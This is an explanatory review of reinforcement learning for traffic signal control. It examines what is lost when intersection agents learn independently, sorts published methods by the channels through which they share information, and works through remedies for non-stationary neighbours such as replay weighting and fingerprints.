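# Independent reinforcement learning for traffic signals: what is lost when intersections do not share information

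## Traffic signals as a learning problem

A traffic signal makes conflicting streams of vehicles take turns at an intersection. Many signals repeat a fixed plan, which engineers set by counting the traffic and working out how much green light each stream needs. Adaptive systems such as SCOOT and SCATS, which run in hundreds of cities, adjust the timing using detectors in the road. Researchers have also spent about two decades applying reinforcement learning to signals. In this approach, a program tries out signal settings, receives a score for the resulting traffic, and over many thousands of trials shifts towards settings that score better.

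A city has hundreds or thousands of signals, and the vehicles that one signal releases soon arrive at the next. The field's basic tools were developed for a single learning program at a single intersection, and most of the difficulties begin when there are many.

### One intersection

Vehicles arrive at an intersection on incoming lanes and leave it on outgoing lanes. A movement is a path from an incoming lane to an outgoing lane. Some movements conflict. For example, northbound and eastbound traffic cannot both go straight through at the same time. A phase is a set of non-conflicting movements that get a green light together. Controlling a signal means choosing which phase runs and for how long.

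*CoordLight* (Zhang, Goel and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical four-way intersection with twelve incoming and twelve outgoing lanes, which allow 36 movements. Right turns may go at any time, and eight phases control the rest. Four of them serve opposite directions together (north–south straight on, north–south left turns, and the same for east–west), and each of the other four gives a green light to both straight and left-turn traffic from one incoming road. Real streets are less regular. The example T-junction in *CROSS* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has three phases, and the 30 signals in a simulated part of Monaco have from two to six.

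Switching phases takes time because a yellow light, usually followed by a moment with every light red, lets vehicles stop or clear the intersection before conflicting traffic starts. *A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods* (Wei, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) puts this transition at 3 to 6 seconds. In the experiments, the simulator imposes the yellow period, so the learning program cannot skip it.

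The program chooses a phase at fixed intervals. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Large-scale Traffic Signal Control* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2019), which reports the Monaco experiment, used a decision every 5 seconds with 2 seconds of yellow after a switch. *Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks for Traffic Signal Control* (Ault and Sharon, 2021) introduced RESCO, a collection of test problems with a decision every 10 seconds and 3 seconds of yellow. Long intervals make the signal slow to react, while short ones leave little time for computation and communication. Frequent switching also raises safety concerns and wastes time, since a program that switched at every opportunity would spend 40% of its time on yellow under the 5-second scheme and 30% under the 10-second one.

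Most of these programs may switch from any phase to any other, but signals on real streets are more restricted. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) applied the phase rules that US traffic agencies use, and several versions of those rules prohibited roughly 43% of the switches that a simulator permits.

### State, action and reward

Researchers usually model the problem as a Markov decision process. At each step t, the program observes a state s, takes an action a, and receives a reward r. The road then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The word "Markov" refers to the central assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

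For a traffic signal, the action is the next phase. The state consists of the current phase and the traffic on the incoming lanes, typically the number of stopped and approaching vehicles in each lane. Detector range varies between studies. Chu and colleagues counted vehicles within 50 metres of the intersection, while Ault and Sharon used a range of 200 metres in their main comparison.

The reward is usually minus the queue length or minus the waiting time. Chu and colleagues combined the two. For each incoming lane, they added the queue length to 0.2 times the waiting time, in seconds, of the first vehicle, and the reward was minus the sum over all lanes. A lane with six stopped cars, the first of which has waited 40 seconds, therefore contributes −(6 + 0.2 × 40) = −14. Drivers care about how long their trip takes, but a trip time is known only once the vehicle has left the network, after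 many signals have affected it, whereas the queue in each lane can be measured after every decision.

The program's aim is to maximise the return, the discounted sum of all future rewards:

G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. With γ = 0.99 and a decision every 5 seconds, a queue 500 seconds from now has a little over a third of the weight of a queue now. In 500 seconds, a vehicle can pass several intersections.

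### Q-learning, experience replay and actor-critic methods

Q-learning works with an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return that follows from choosing phase a in state s and then choosing as well as possible. After every step the program corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over all phases a′ available in the new state s′, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a better-informed one, which is the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next phase. Suppose the estimate for a north–south green is −50. The program picks that phase, receives −10, and reaches a state whose best phase has an estimate of −45. With γ = 0.99, the better-informed estimate is −10 − 44.55 = −54.55, which is 4.55 below the old one. With α = 0.1, the program lowers the old estimate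 to about −50.5.

A program that always chose the phase with the highest estimate would never learn the value of the others. The common remedy is to choose a phase at random with a small probability ε and the one with the highest estimate otherwise. Chu and colleagues started with purely random choices and lowered ε to 0.01 over the first half of training. Amato (2024) notes in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that Q-learning converges to the correct values, given enough exploration and a learning rate that shrinks over time. This guarantee covers a single learner that observes the full state, and neither condition holds in a network of signals that learn separately.

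There are far too many possible combinations of queues for a table with one entry per state and phase. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network that takes the state as input and returns one estimate per phase. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made this work on video games with the help of experience replay. Their program stored each step as a record (state, action, reward, next state) in a large memory and trained on records drawn from it at random. Each record can be used in many updates, so the program needs less data. Random draws also avoid training on runs of similar steps, which are common at a traffic signal because one moment looks very much like the moment five seconds before. Because the memory mixes records from many past versions of the program, a sudden change in behaviour does not swamp the training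 data.

This assumes that old records still describe how traffic responds today, which is reasonable at an isolated intersection with stable traffic patterns.

Actor-critic methods store a policy directly. One network, the actor, gives a probability for each phase. A second network, the critic, estimates the return V(s) to expect from a state. After each step the program computes

δ = r + γ V(s′) − V(s)

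which is positive when things went better than the critic predicted and negative when they went worse. The update raises the probability of the chosen phase in the first case and lowers it in the second, while the critic moves towards the new evidence. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) is a standard version. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is another, which keeps each change to the policy small.

These methods normally learn from new experience and then discard it, so they need a lot of data. On a simulated 4×4 grid with one learner at each intersection, Ault and Sharon needed about 1,400 training episodes for PPO and about 100 for deep Q-learning.

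### Many intersections

Here, an agent is the learning program that controls the lights at one intersection. Several agents on one road network face a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Decentralised" means that each agent picks its own action. "Partially observable" means that each agent sees only part of the state that determines what happens next. For example, a column of cars two blocks away will reach the intersection within a minute or two, but the detectors there do not register it yet. Amato defines the Dec-POMDP by a tuple ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Oᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩, and each part has a counterpart on the road.

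| Symbol | Definition | On a road network |
|---|---|---|
| I | the set of n agents | one for each intersection with signals |
| S | the set of states | positions and speeds of all vehicles, current phases of all signals |
| Aᵢ | the actions of agent i | the phases at intersection i |
| T(s, **a**, s′) | probability of moving from s to s′ after the joint action **a** = (a₁, …, aₙ) | how traffic moves once every signal has set its lights |
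| R(s, **a**) | the reward for the joint action | for example, minus the total queue in the network |
| Oᵢ | the possible observations of agent i | queues and approaching vehicles on its own incoming lanes |
| O(**a**, s′, **o**) | probability of the joint observation **o** | what the detectors register |
| H, γ | number of steps, discount factor | length of the simulated period, weight of later queues |

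Each agent has a local policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ), which gives the probability of choosing each phase given hᵢ, the history of the agent's own observations and actions. The history matters because one partial observation can be a poor guide to the true state. Many traffic studies use only the current observation, but Chu and colleagues gave their actor-critic agents a recurrent network, which retains a short memory.

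Strictly speaking, a Dec-POMDP has one reward that the whole team shares, but traffic researchers often use the term more loosely. In both CoordLight and CROSS, each agent receives its own reward, and the stated objective is the sum of rewards over all agents. The goal for the network is the same under both definitions, but each agent is learning to maximize something different.

A single program could control every intersection. It would observe the whole network and learn one policy from joint states to joint actions, and ordinary Q-learning would apply without change. The obstacle is the number of joint actions. Chu and colleagues tested their methods on a 5×5 grid with five phases at each intersection, which gives 5²⁵ combinations, or about 3 × 10¹⁷. A standard Q-network needs one output for each combination. A computer that compared a billion combinations per second would take more than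 nine years to choose the phases for a single five-second interval. On the largest network in the CoordLight tests, which has 196 intersections, eight phases at each would give about 10¹⁷⁷ combinations.

Chu and colleagues also note that a central controller needs every measurement in the city sent to one place in real time, which causes delays and failures.

Li, Zeng and Yu (2025) defend central control in *Single-agent Reinforcement Learning Model for Regional Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*. They argue that cities already manage their signals from one control centre, and that splitting the problem among many agents distorts it. At each step, their single program picks one intersection and lengthens or shortens its north–south green by 2 seconds, or leaves it unchanged. With M intersections, it chooses among 3M actions instead of 3ᴹ, which is 75 for a grid of 25. In simulation, average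 travel time fell to 63% of its level under a fixed plan.

However, the program acts on only one signal per 100-second cycle, so in a network of 25 each signal would get a turn about every 42 minutes on average. Li and colleagues compared it only with a fixed signal plan and have not yet tried networks with hundreds of intersections. Their result shows that central control is possible if the program gives up most of its freedom to act, but the full joint problem remains as large as before.

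The simplest way to avoid comparing every joint action is to give each intersection its own learner. On the 5×5 grid, that means 25 agents, each comparing five phases. Amato notes that any single-agent method can be used, with each agent running it separately. An independent learner trains only on its own observations, actions and rewards, and treats all other agents, including those at neighboring intersections, as part of the environment.

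Giving each learner a smaller choice does not make the underlying problem easy. Finding the best policy for an ordinary Markov decision process takes time polynomial in the problem's size, but for a Dec-POMDP it takes roughly doubly exponential time in the worst case. Independent learners do not search for that best policy. How much does a road network lose when its signals learn without sharing information, what causes the loss, and when is it small enough to ignore?

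### Fixed-time plans and greedy control

Answering that takes something to compare the learners with, and two older methods appear in most experiments.

A fixed-time plan repeats the same phases for the same durations. Traffic engineers often derive one from Webster's formula, which Wei and colleagues set out. In simplified form the cycle length is

C = N × L / (1 − V / Vmax)

where N is the number of phases, L the time lost at each change, V the hourly traffic in the busiest lane of each phase added together, and Vmax the number of vehicles per hour that a lane could pass if the light never changed. With four phases, 4 seconds lost per change, and a Vmax of 1,800, a V of 1,080 gives a 40-second cycle. Raise V by a third to 1,440 and the cycle doubles to 80 seconds. Each phase then gets green time in proportion to its traffic. The formula assumes that vehicles arrive at a uniform rate, which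 real traffic does not do for long.

Fixed plans can coordinate the signals along a street without any communication between them. If two intersections are 400 metres apart and traffic moves at 50 km/h, starting the second green 29 seconds after the first lets a column of cars pass both without stopping. Engineers call this a green wave. In its basic form, it works in only one direction and needs the same cycle length at every signal.

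At each decision, greedy control gives green to the phase with the most vehicles waiting and approaching. It ignores the future and neighbouring intersections. Because it needs no training, a learning method that cannot beat it is hard to justify. Many studies also compare against max-pressure control, a related rule that accounts for queues on the outgoing roads as well.

### Simulators

Nearly all the evidence comes from simulation. The basic reason, given in *CityFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2019), is that real traffic produces data too slowly. At one data point per minute, a real city produces 1,440 a day. Chu and colleagues trained for a million steps of 5 seconds, about 58 days of nonstop traffic, and the signals were still poorly controlled for much of that time.

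Two open-source simulators dominate, SUMO and CityFlow, and both simulate each vehicle individually. SUMO comes from the German Aerospace Center, and *VissimRL* (2026) describes it as one of the most widely used in academic work. It models car-following, lane changes and random variation in departures (*sumoITScontrol*, 2026). CityFlow dates from 2019 and was built for reinforcement learning and for speed. On a 30×30 grid with tens of thousands of vehicles, Zhang and colleagues measured 72 simulation steps per second with eight processor threads, about 25 times SUMO's rate. With one-second steps, CityFlow would simulate an hour of traffic in 50 seconds, compared with about 20 minutes for SUMO.

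*LibSignal* (Mei, Lei and colleagues, 2022) lists 21 learning methods, of which 11 used SUMO and 10 used CityFlow as their simulator.

Ault and Sharon, who built RESCO on SUMO, argue that transport researchers have not calibrated and examined CityFlow as rigorously as SUMO. They add that the claim that the two simulators give equivalent results rests on simplified grid networks. They also find little support for the claim that CityFlow's popular Manhattan scenario represents real streets and demand.

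The figures in the CityFlow paper support the first objection. Zhang and colleagues compared average trip durations in the two simulators at five traffic volumes, from 100 to 500 vehicles an hour. The results differed by about 1% at most, with the largest difference at the highest volume. But the average trip at that volume was only about five seconds longer than at the lowest, so the comparison did not include congested roads, where the behaviour of one signal matters most to the next.

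More recent work by Al Rafi and colleagues softens the criticism a little. They adjusted the vehicle settings on ten networks of 1 to 16 signals until CityFlow and SUMO matched on travel time and number of completed trips, so careful calibration can make the two simulators agree, at least on small networks. The study also gives reason for caution about simulators generally, because controllers did worse whenever conditions differed from those in training, and worst when a countdown delayed each phase change, as it does at many real signals.

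### Measures of success

Average travel time is the mean time vehicles spend in the network. Average delay is the mean time they lose compared with free-flow travel. Studies also report queue length and throughput, the number of completed trips.

Mei and colleagues consider travel time and throughput the more reliable measures. Queue length depends on what counts as a stopped vehicle. True delay is known only after a trip ends, so some studies estimate it during the trip from how far vehicles' speeds are below the limit. Mei and colleagues found that this estimate does not reflect the actual delay.

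Percentage improvements on different measures are not comparable either. In one RESCO network, a part of Cologne, independent deep Q-learners reached an average delay of 22 seconds on trips that averaged 86 seconds. Cutting that delay by 10% would shorten the average trip by less than 3%.

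## What counts as not sharing information

Researchers often call a method "independent" or "decentralised" even though its agents share information. Zhang and colleagues call the algorithm in CoordLight fully decentralised, although each agent reads the traffic at neighbouring intersections. *Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Critical Infrastructures* (Ding and Pournaras, 2026) uses "decentralised" for agents that send each other their network weights. A method's name is therefore a poor guide to what its agents share, and it is safer to check each route that information could take.

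There are six such routes, or channels, and for each one it matters whether agents use it in training, in operation or in both. Most training happens in a simulator, where one program already holds all the data on every vehicle, so sharing takes almost no effort. In operation, shared data has to reach a roadside controller within a few seconds.

### Six channels

**Observations.** An agent's input can include queues or current phases at other intersections. A policy trained with this input also needs it in operation, which requires detectors at every intersection and a data link between controllers. A dozen lane counts every few seconds is very little data, but it has to arrive on time. To avoid the delays of network-wide communication, Chu and colleagues let agents exchange measurements only with adjacent intersections. Links also fail. When a neighbour's data is missing, CoordLight fills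 the gap with zeros and masks it, so that the neural network does not treat an unknown queue as an empty road.

**Rewards.** A reward can count queues at other intersections. Agents need rewards only to learn, and a trained controller picks its phases from its input alone. Chu and colleagues therefore allow a reward that covers the whole network, even though they rule out network-wide observations. Training in a simulator needs no extra equipment on the street, but an agent that kept learning after installation would need a communication link to receive queue data from the other intersections after every decision.

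In parameter sharing, many agents use one set of neural network weights, which is trained on the experience of all of them. *Toward A Thousand Lights* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) uses this approach in a system called MPLight. Each agent feeds its own observation into the shared Q-network and gets back its own estimates, so two agents with different queues can choose different phases at the same moment.

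The difference from separate learning lies in the update. If Lᵢ is the training error on agent i's experience and η is the learning rate, separate agents compute

θᵢ ← θᵢ − η ∇Lᵢ(θᵢ)

while N agents with common weights compute

θ ← θ − η (1/N) Σⱼ ∇Lⱼ(θ)

In the second formula, a traffic jam at one intersection changes how all the others will act. The agents in MPLight also write to one replay memory. Chen and colleagues tested MPLight on 2,510 signals in Manhattan, where each agent made a decision every 10 seconds in half-hour episodes. Together the agents generate about 450,000 records per episode, compared with 180 for an agent learning alone.

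Because intersections differ, a network with shared parameters may control a major junction well and a quiet one badly. To deal with this, MPLight uses a network called FRAP, which learns how phases compete for green time whatever the layout, and enters zeros for movements that a smaller intersection lacks. In Chen and colleagues' tests on synthetic traffic, training converged in fewer episodes with parameter sharing than without it.

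After training, each controller can store its own copy of the weights and needs no link to use them. Ding and Pournaras describe a variant without a central computer, in which each agent keeps its own network but periodically averages its weights with those of its neighbours. If this training took place on the street, the controllers would need a link until it ended.

A fingerprint describes the current policies of other agents. In Chu and colleagues' MA2C method, it consists of the probabilities that each neighbour assigned to its phases at the previous step. The fingerprint is part of the agent's input, so the agent must receive it during both training and operation, over the same link that carries the neighbour's queue data.

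A learned message is a short list of numbers whose meaning emerges in training, unlike a queue length, which means the same thing to everyone. One part of the network turns an agent's observation into the list, another part uses the lists received from other agents, and training adjusts both. CoLight, a baseline in *VLALight* (2026), works this way. It uses graph attention, in which each agent combines its neighbours' lists and gives more weight to those that matter more in the current situation. Learned messages require a communication link during operation and matching software at both ends.

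An intersection's agent can also receive information from a higher-level agent. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) tested FMA2C, in which a manager for each region observes the traffic crossing the region's borders and sets a goal for the agents below it, such as a preferred direction of flow. This requires two-way communication between the manager and those agents.

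**A central critic.** The critic in an actor-critic method has no job after training, so it can use information that the actor will never have. This is the idea behind centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE). During training, a critic might read every queue in the network and every agent's phase, while each actor learns to choose from its own observations. The operator then discards the critic and installs the actors, which need only their own detectors. Q-learning has no separate critic, but it can follow the same scheme by training the sum of the agents' estimates against a common reward:

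Q(s, **a**) ≈ Σᵢ Qᵢ(oᵢ, aᵢ)

Each agent later uses only its own term. Zhang and colleagues object that a critic with global information becomes hard to train as the network grows. Ding and Pournaras worry more about the data, which is hard to collect in one place and may belong to different organisations. Their objection is weaker for traffic signals that learn in a simulator, and they say that privacy is not the main concern there.

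### The strict definition

An agent shares no information if nothing from another agent enters its input, reward or update. Agent i then updates its weights θᵢ using only records (oᵢ, aᵢ, rᵢ, oᵢ′), in which the observations come from its own detectors and the reward from its own lanes. This rules out neighbours' measurements, fingerprints and messages as inputs, and shared weights, a shared replay memory and a central critic in the update.

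Some systems do meet this standard. *A Semi Centralized Training Decentralized Execution Architecture for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaali, Yazdani and Abdoos, 2025) cites an early example from 2011, in which Abdoos and colleagues gave each intersection its own Q-table and used only local states and rewards. Among deep learning methods, the IDQN that Nguyen and colleagues tested also qualifies. Its input covers the signal's current setting and, for each lane, the number of approaching and stopped vehicles, their waiting times and their speed. The reward is the reduction in accumulated delay.

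Zhang and colleagues use the term "independent learning" more loosely. They describe it as the starting point for CoordLight, but each agent's observation already includes its neighbours' states. They add that independent learners often share weights. Agents trained with IPPO may therefore share information through both observations and weights in one paper, and through neither in another.

### Hard cases

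Even agents that meet the strict definition affect one another. When a signal turns green, the cars it releases reach the next intersection half a minute later, which in effect gives the agent there information about its neighbour's choice. The definition ignores this influence, because otherwise no two signals on connected roads could be independent. Ding and Pournaras compare this influence with federated learning, where many computers train a common model on their own data and pool the results. There, one computer's learning does not alter the data that another collects, whereas a change in one traffic signal agent's policy changes the traffic from which its neighbours learn.

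MPLight is harder to classify. Its agents send no messages, but they fail the strict definition because they share weights and a replay memory. Their input is also hard to measure locally. It includes the pressure of each movement, which depends on the queue on the road that the movement leads into. That queue forms at the far end of the road, behind the next signal's stop line. On Chen and colleagues' synthetic grid, roads are 300 metres long. Ten waiting cars fill perhaps 75 metres, so even the nearest is about 225 metres from the agent's intersection. Detectors with the 50-metre range that Chu and colleagues assumed would miss all ten.

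Papers on max-pressure control, the older rule that uses the same quantity without learning, disagree about whether this is sharing. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (2026) places the rule in a family of methods that use only locally observed information. *Decentralized Deep Reinforcement Learning for Network Level Traffic Signal Control* (2020) describes it as requiring local queue lengths and an exchange of information between adjacent intersections, for which ordinary loop detectors suffice. The answer probably depends on whether the agent measures the far queue with its own camera or gets the number from the neighbour's detectors, in which case the agents are sharing observations. A simulator hides this difference because it supplies any queue length to any agent directly.

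IA2C (independent advantage actor-critic), a baseline used by Chu and colleagues, has the most misleading name. In their equations, each agent's actor and critic take the states of the agent and all its neighbours as input and learn from the reward of the whole network. The agents therefore share both state and reward information, and only their weights are separate.

*Traffic Signal Control with Communicative Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), a later simulation study of two districts of Bologna, describes IA2C inconsistently. In its introduction, IA2C agents observe local traffic, may not communicate, and receive a reward that measures global traffic. In its equations, as in those of Chu and colleagues, they receive the states of the whole neighbourhood. The study also changes MA2C's reward, which originally covered every intersection with less weight on distant ones, so that it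 extends only to the agent's neighbours. Because IA2C agents already receive their neighbours' states, comparing them with MA2C agents does not test the absence of communication against its presence, although the introduction alone would suggest that it does.

An independent learner with a neighbourhood reward also fails the strict definition, but only while it trains. Afterwards it runs on its own detectors and needs no link to other intersections, so its street equipment is the same as a strictly independent agent's. The same is true of agents with shared weights or a central critic, provided that each acts on its own observations. Sharing in training and sharing in operation are therefore separate decisions with very different costs, and a city could accept the first without paying for the second.

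"Decentralised execution" can still require a link between intersections. Rezaali and colleagues propose SEMI-CTDE, a design that divides the road network into regions. It measures queues in a warm-up simulation, connects intersections whose congestion depends strongly on one another, and drops connections below a threshold. Each group that remains connected becomes a region. Agents in a region share weights and a replay memory, and each reward is a weighted mix of a local and a regional term. Rezaali and colleagues call execution decentralised because each intersection picks its own phase. But the input combines local measurements with a summary of the region, and in operation that summary has to come from the other intersections.

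CoordLight also needs data from neighbouring intersections in operation. Each agent's actor takes as input the traffic at up to four adjacent intersections, and its critic also takes the phases those neighbours have just chosen. All agents share the same weights. Zhang and colleagues reasonably call this decentralised because no critic receives data from the whole network, but this does not make the agents independent.

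### The main methods by channel

The table shows which channels each method uses. "Own lanes" means the incoming lanes at the agent's intersection. The IDQN and IPPO entries describe the versions that Nguyen and colleagues tested.

| Method | Agent's input | Reward counts | Weights | Fingerprints | Learned messages | Critic's input | Link in operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDQN | own lanes | own intersection | separate | no | no | no critic | no |
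| IPPO | own lanes | own intersection | separate | no | no | own lanes | no |
| IDQN with a neighbourhood reward | own lanes | own and adjacent intersections | separate | no | no | no critic | no |
| Actor-critic with a central critic | own lanes | usually the whole network | separate or common | no | no | whole network | no |
| IA2C | own and neighbours' lanes | whole network | separate | no | no | own and neighbours' lanes | yes |
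| MA2C | own and neighbours' lanes | whole network, distant parts less | separate | yes | no | same as the agent's | yes |
| MPLight | own lanes and queues on outgoing roads | incoming minus outgoing queues | common to all | no | no | no critic | only if a neighbour measures the outgoing queues |
| CoLight | own lanes, plus messages | own intersection | common to all | no | yes | no critic | yes |
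| SEMI-CTDE | own lanes and a regional summary | own intersection and region | common within a region | no | no | no critic | yes |
| CoordLight | own and neighbours' lanes | incoming plus outgoing queues | common to all | no | no | also neighbours' current phases | yes |

### How to read a comparison

A comparison of two systems measures the value of sharing information only if nothing else differs between them. Ideally, the same algorithm runs twice on the same roads and traffic, with equal tuning effort, and one information channel is open in one run and closed in the other. Few published comparisons meet all these conditions.

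Comparing MA2C with IA2C comes fairly close to testing what is lost without shared information, but the test is narrower than it seems because both methods read the neighbours' lanes and learn from other intersections' queues. The gap between them measures the combined effect of adding fingerprints and reducing the weight of other agents' signals.

Besides coordinating with neighbours, CoordLight introduces a more detailed description of each lane, including how far the first moving vehicle is from the end of the queue. When Zhang and colleagues gave this description to IPPO and to SocialLight, a rival method, both performed better on the New York network. Some of CoordLight's lead over older methods may therefore come from more detailed information about each intersection's own lanes, which an independent learner could also use.

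Uneven tuning can distort a comparison just as much. Nguyen and colleagues tried six learning rates and three discount factors for IDQN and also tuned MPLight, but ran IPPO and FMA2C with default settings. The best learning rate for IDQN was a hundred times larger on some road networks than on others, so a method run with its defaults might perform far below its best. If IDQN beats FMA2C in that study, part of the reason may be that only IDQN was tuned.

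Chen and colleagues ran a more controlled test in Manhattan, where adding pressure to an otherwise unchanged FRAP model cut average travel time from 513 to 473 seconds. But they added pressure to both the input and the reward, so the experiment does not show how much each change contributed.

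## Neighbours that change while an agent learns

An independent learner treats neighbouring signals as part of its environment, but those signals are also learning, and every update changes how they switch their lights. A phase that cleared the queue well early in training may do badly later, even if the roads and the amount of traffic stay the same. Researchers call this non-stationarity, and many traffic papers give it as the reason independent learners fail.

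### The environment one agent experiences

The traffic itself follows fixed rules. If agent i chooses phase aᵢ and all the other agents together choose a₋ᵢ, the road moves from state s to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ). An independent learner does not record a₋ᵢ. What it experiences is an average over the others' choices, weighted by how often they currently make them:

Pᵢᵗ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢᵗ(a₋ᵢ | s) P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

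The sum runs over every combination of the other agents' phases, and π₋ᵢᵗ gives the probability of each combination at time t in training. The agent's expected reward is averaged in the same way. In *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017) write a single agent's learning problem this way and point out that π₋ᵢ changes over time. P on the right-hand side stays the same throughout training, while Pᵢᵗ on the left changes whenever another agent updates its policy.

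The proof that Q-learning converges assumes fixed transition probabilities and a fixed reward function. Under that assumption, every correction pulls the estimates towards the same correct values, and a shrinking learning rate averages out the noise. When the neighbours learn too, the correct values change, and the shrinking learning rate makes the estimates follow those changes more and more slowly. *Network-wide traffic signal control optimization using a multi-agent deep reinforcement learning* (2021) calls this the moving-target problem.

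### Changing demand and limited sight

Traffic demand also changes over time. Rush hour alters the arrivals at a signal whether or not any other signal is learning, even at an isolated intersection. Ding and Pournaras distinguish this external drift from change caused by other learners. Unlike rush-hour traffic, other learners can adapt to an agent. When the agent changes its policy, its neighbours adapt, and their adaptation changes the agent's environment again.

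Partial observability can exist even in a stationary environment. Two different traffic situations can look the same to the detectors, so the agent sees the same action lead to different results. If every agent stopped learning, the non-stationarity caused by learning would disappear, but the rush hour and the detectors' blind spots would remain.

Papers do not always distinguish these three. *Quantifying the Impact of Non-Stationarity in Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2020) uses "non-stationarity" for all of them, although its experiments vary only the demand and the detectors.

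### A worked example

Suppose a downstream agent can give a green light to either the main road or the side road. The side road always has 4 cars to let through. The main road has 8 if a platoon (a column of cars released together) arrives from the upstream signal, and otherwise none. The downstream agent cannot see the platoon coming, and its reward is the number of cars it lets through.

At first, the upstream agent releases a platoon with probability 0.8. The main road is then worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 cars on average, more than the side road's 4. Later, the upstream agent learns a different policy and releases a platoon with probability 0.3. The main road is now worth 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 cars on average, so the side road is the right choice.

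An agent that learns only from its latest experience adjusts fairly soon. With a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate for the main road after n further tries is on average 2.4 + 4 × 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 4 on the ninth try.

An agent with a replay memory may take far longer. If half the records in the memory are old and half are new, a platoon appears in 55% of them. The agent estimates 0.55 × 8 = 4.4 cars and keeps choosing the main road, where it now serves 2.4 cars instead of the 4 it could serve by switching. Its estimate drops below 4 only when more than 60% of the records are new.

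How long that takes depends on the size of the memory. Chu and colleagues' deep Q-learners stored up to 1,000 records and made one decision every 5 seconds, so 60% of the memory is replaced in 50 minutes of simulated traffic. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning for Weakly Cooperative Multiagent Traffic Control Problem*, used a memory of 200,000 records and hour-long episodes of 360 decisions each, so replacing 60% takes about 333 episodes.

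Better detectors would also solve the problem in this example. An agent that could see whether a platoon was coming would serve the main road if it was and the side road if it was not. This rule is right at both probabilities, so the neighbour's change no longer affects what the agent should do, though it still lowers the average number of cars served from 7.2 to 5.2.

### Remedies for stale experience

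The simplest remedy is to store less past experience. *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes one early method that disabled experience replay and another that restricted it, and notes that both make learning less sample-efficient. Neither method needs information from other agents.

Foerster and colleagues tested the option without replay in the video game StarCraft, with teams of three or five soldiers. A separate agent controlled each soldier and saw only part of the map. Agents without replay performed poorly in every setting, and always worse than agents with ordinary replay, even though those learned from stale records. Once exploration became rare, the agents without replay learned only about the situations that their current policy led to, and their estimates for all other situations went out of date. A very short memory, though meant to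 stabilise learning, can therefore also cause some instability.

Another option is to keep old records but give them less weight. In Zhang and colleagues' CIL-DDQN method, each record starts with a weight of 1, which is multiplied by 0.995 after every episode. The error is multiplied by this weight before it is squared, so a record 138 episodes old has a weight of about one half and contributes about a quarter as much to the training loss as a new record with the same error. The agent needs to know only the age of its own records. But age is a crude guide to how outdated a record is, because a neighbour may change a lot in ten episodes and hardly at all in the next hundred.

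Liu, Qin and colleagues, in *Multiple intersections traffic signal control based on cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning*, base each record's weight on how much the agent's policy has changed since the record was stored. The record includes the probabilities that the policy gave to its phases at that time. When the agent draws the record for training, it computes d, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the old probabilities and the current ones. It then weights the record in proportion to e⁻ᵈ.

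This too works without information from other agents, but the weight depends on how much the agent itself has changed, while the records become outdated because its neighbours change. A neighbour can switch to a new policy before the agent's own estimates have moved, and the old records then still have almost full weight. If the weight measured the upstream agent's change in the example above, each old record would count 0.59 and the estimate would be 3.9 cars, just low enough to make the agent choose the side road.

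**Importance weights** correct the records exactly, but they require the neighbours' policies. In the version by Foerster and colleagues, each record includes the probability that the other agents gave, at the time, to the actions they took. During training, the agent weights the record by

w = π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) now / π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) at the time of recording

In the example, an old record with a platoon gets the weight 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375, and an old record without one gets 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5. With these weights, platoons make up 30% of the old experience, so the whole memory gives the correct estimate of 2.4 cars.

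The drawback is that the weights multiply across agents, so a few records can dominate an update. Four neighbours that each contribute a factor of 3.5 give a weight of about 150. Foerster and colleagues capped the weights at 2, which keeps training stable but introduces an error. In the example, the cap alone would raise the estimate to about 2.8 cars. The formula is also only approximate when agents do not see the full state, as at traffic signals. In StarCraft with simple feed-forward networks, importance weights did slightly better than ordinary replay.

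A central program that trains all agents in a simulator can easily supply the probabilities. Controllers that learn on the street would need a communication link to exchange them. The importance weights are not needed after training.

### Fingerprints

A fingerprint tells the network which version of the neighbours an old record comes from, rather than discounting the record. Ideally, the input would include the other agents' complete policies, but these are neural networks with far too many weights. Foerster and colleagues noticed that the agent only needs to handle the sequence of policies its neighbours went through during training, so a position along that sequence is enough. They therefore added the training iteration and the current exploration rate ε to each agent's input.

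With this input, the downstream agent in the example can learn that the main road was worth 6.4 cars early in training and 2.4 later. When it chooses a phase, it enters the current iteration and gets the current value. The old records stay useful because the network can still learn from them what holds at every stage.

In the StarCraft tests, this fingerprint greatly improved feed-forward networks and did better than importance weights, but combining the two brought no further gain. Recurrent networks, which have a short memory of past observations, gained less, and in the three-soldier game they gained nothing. Foerster and colleagues found that the recurrent networks could already estimate roughly how far training had progressed, because the other soldiers moved almost at random early on.

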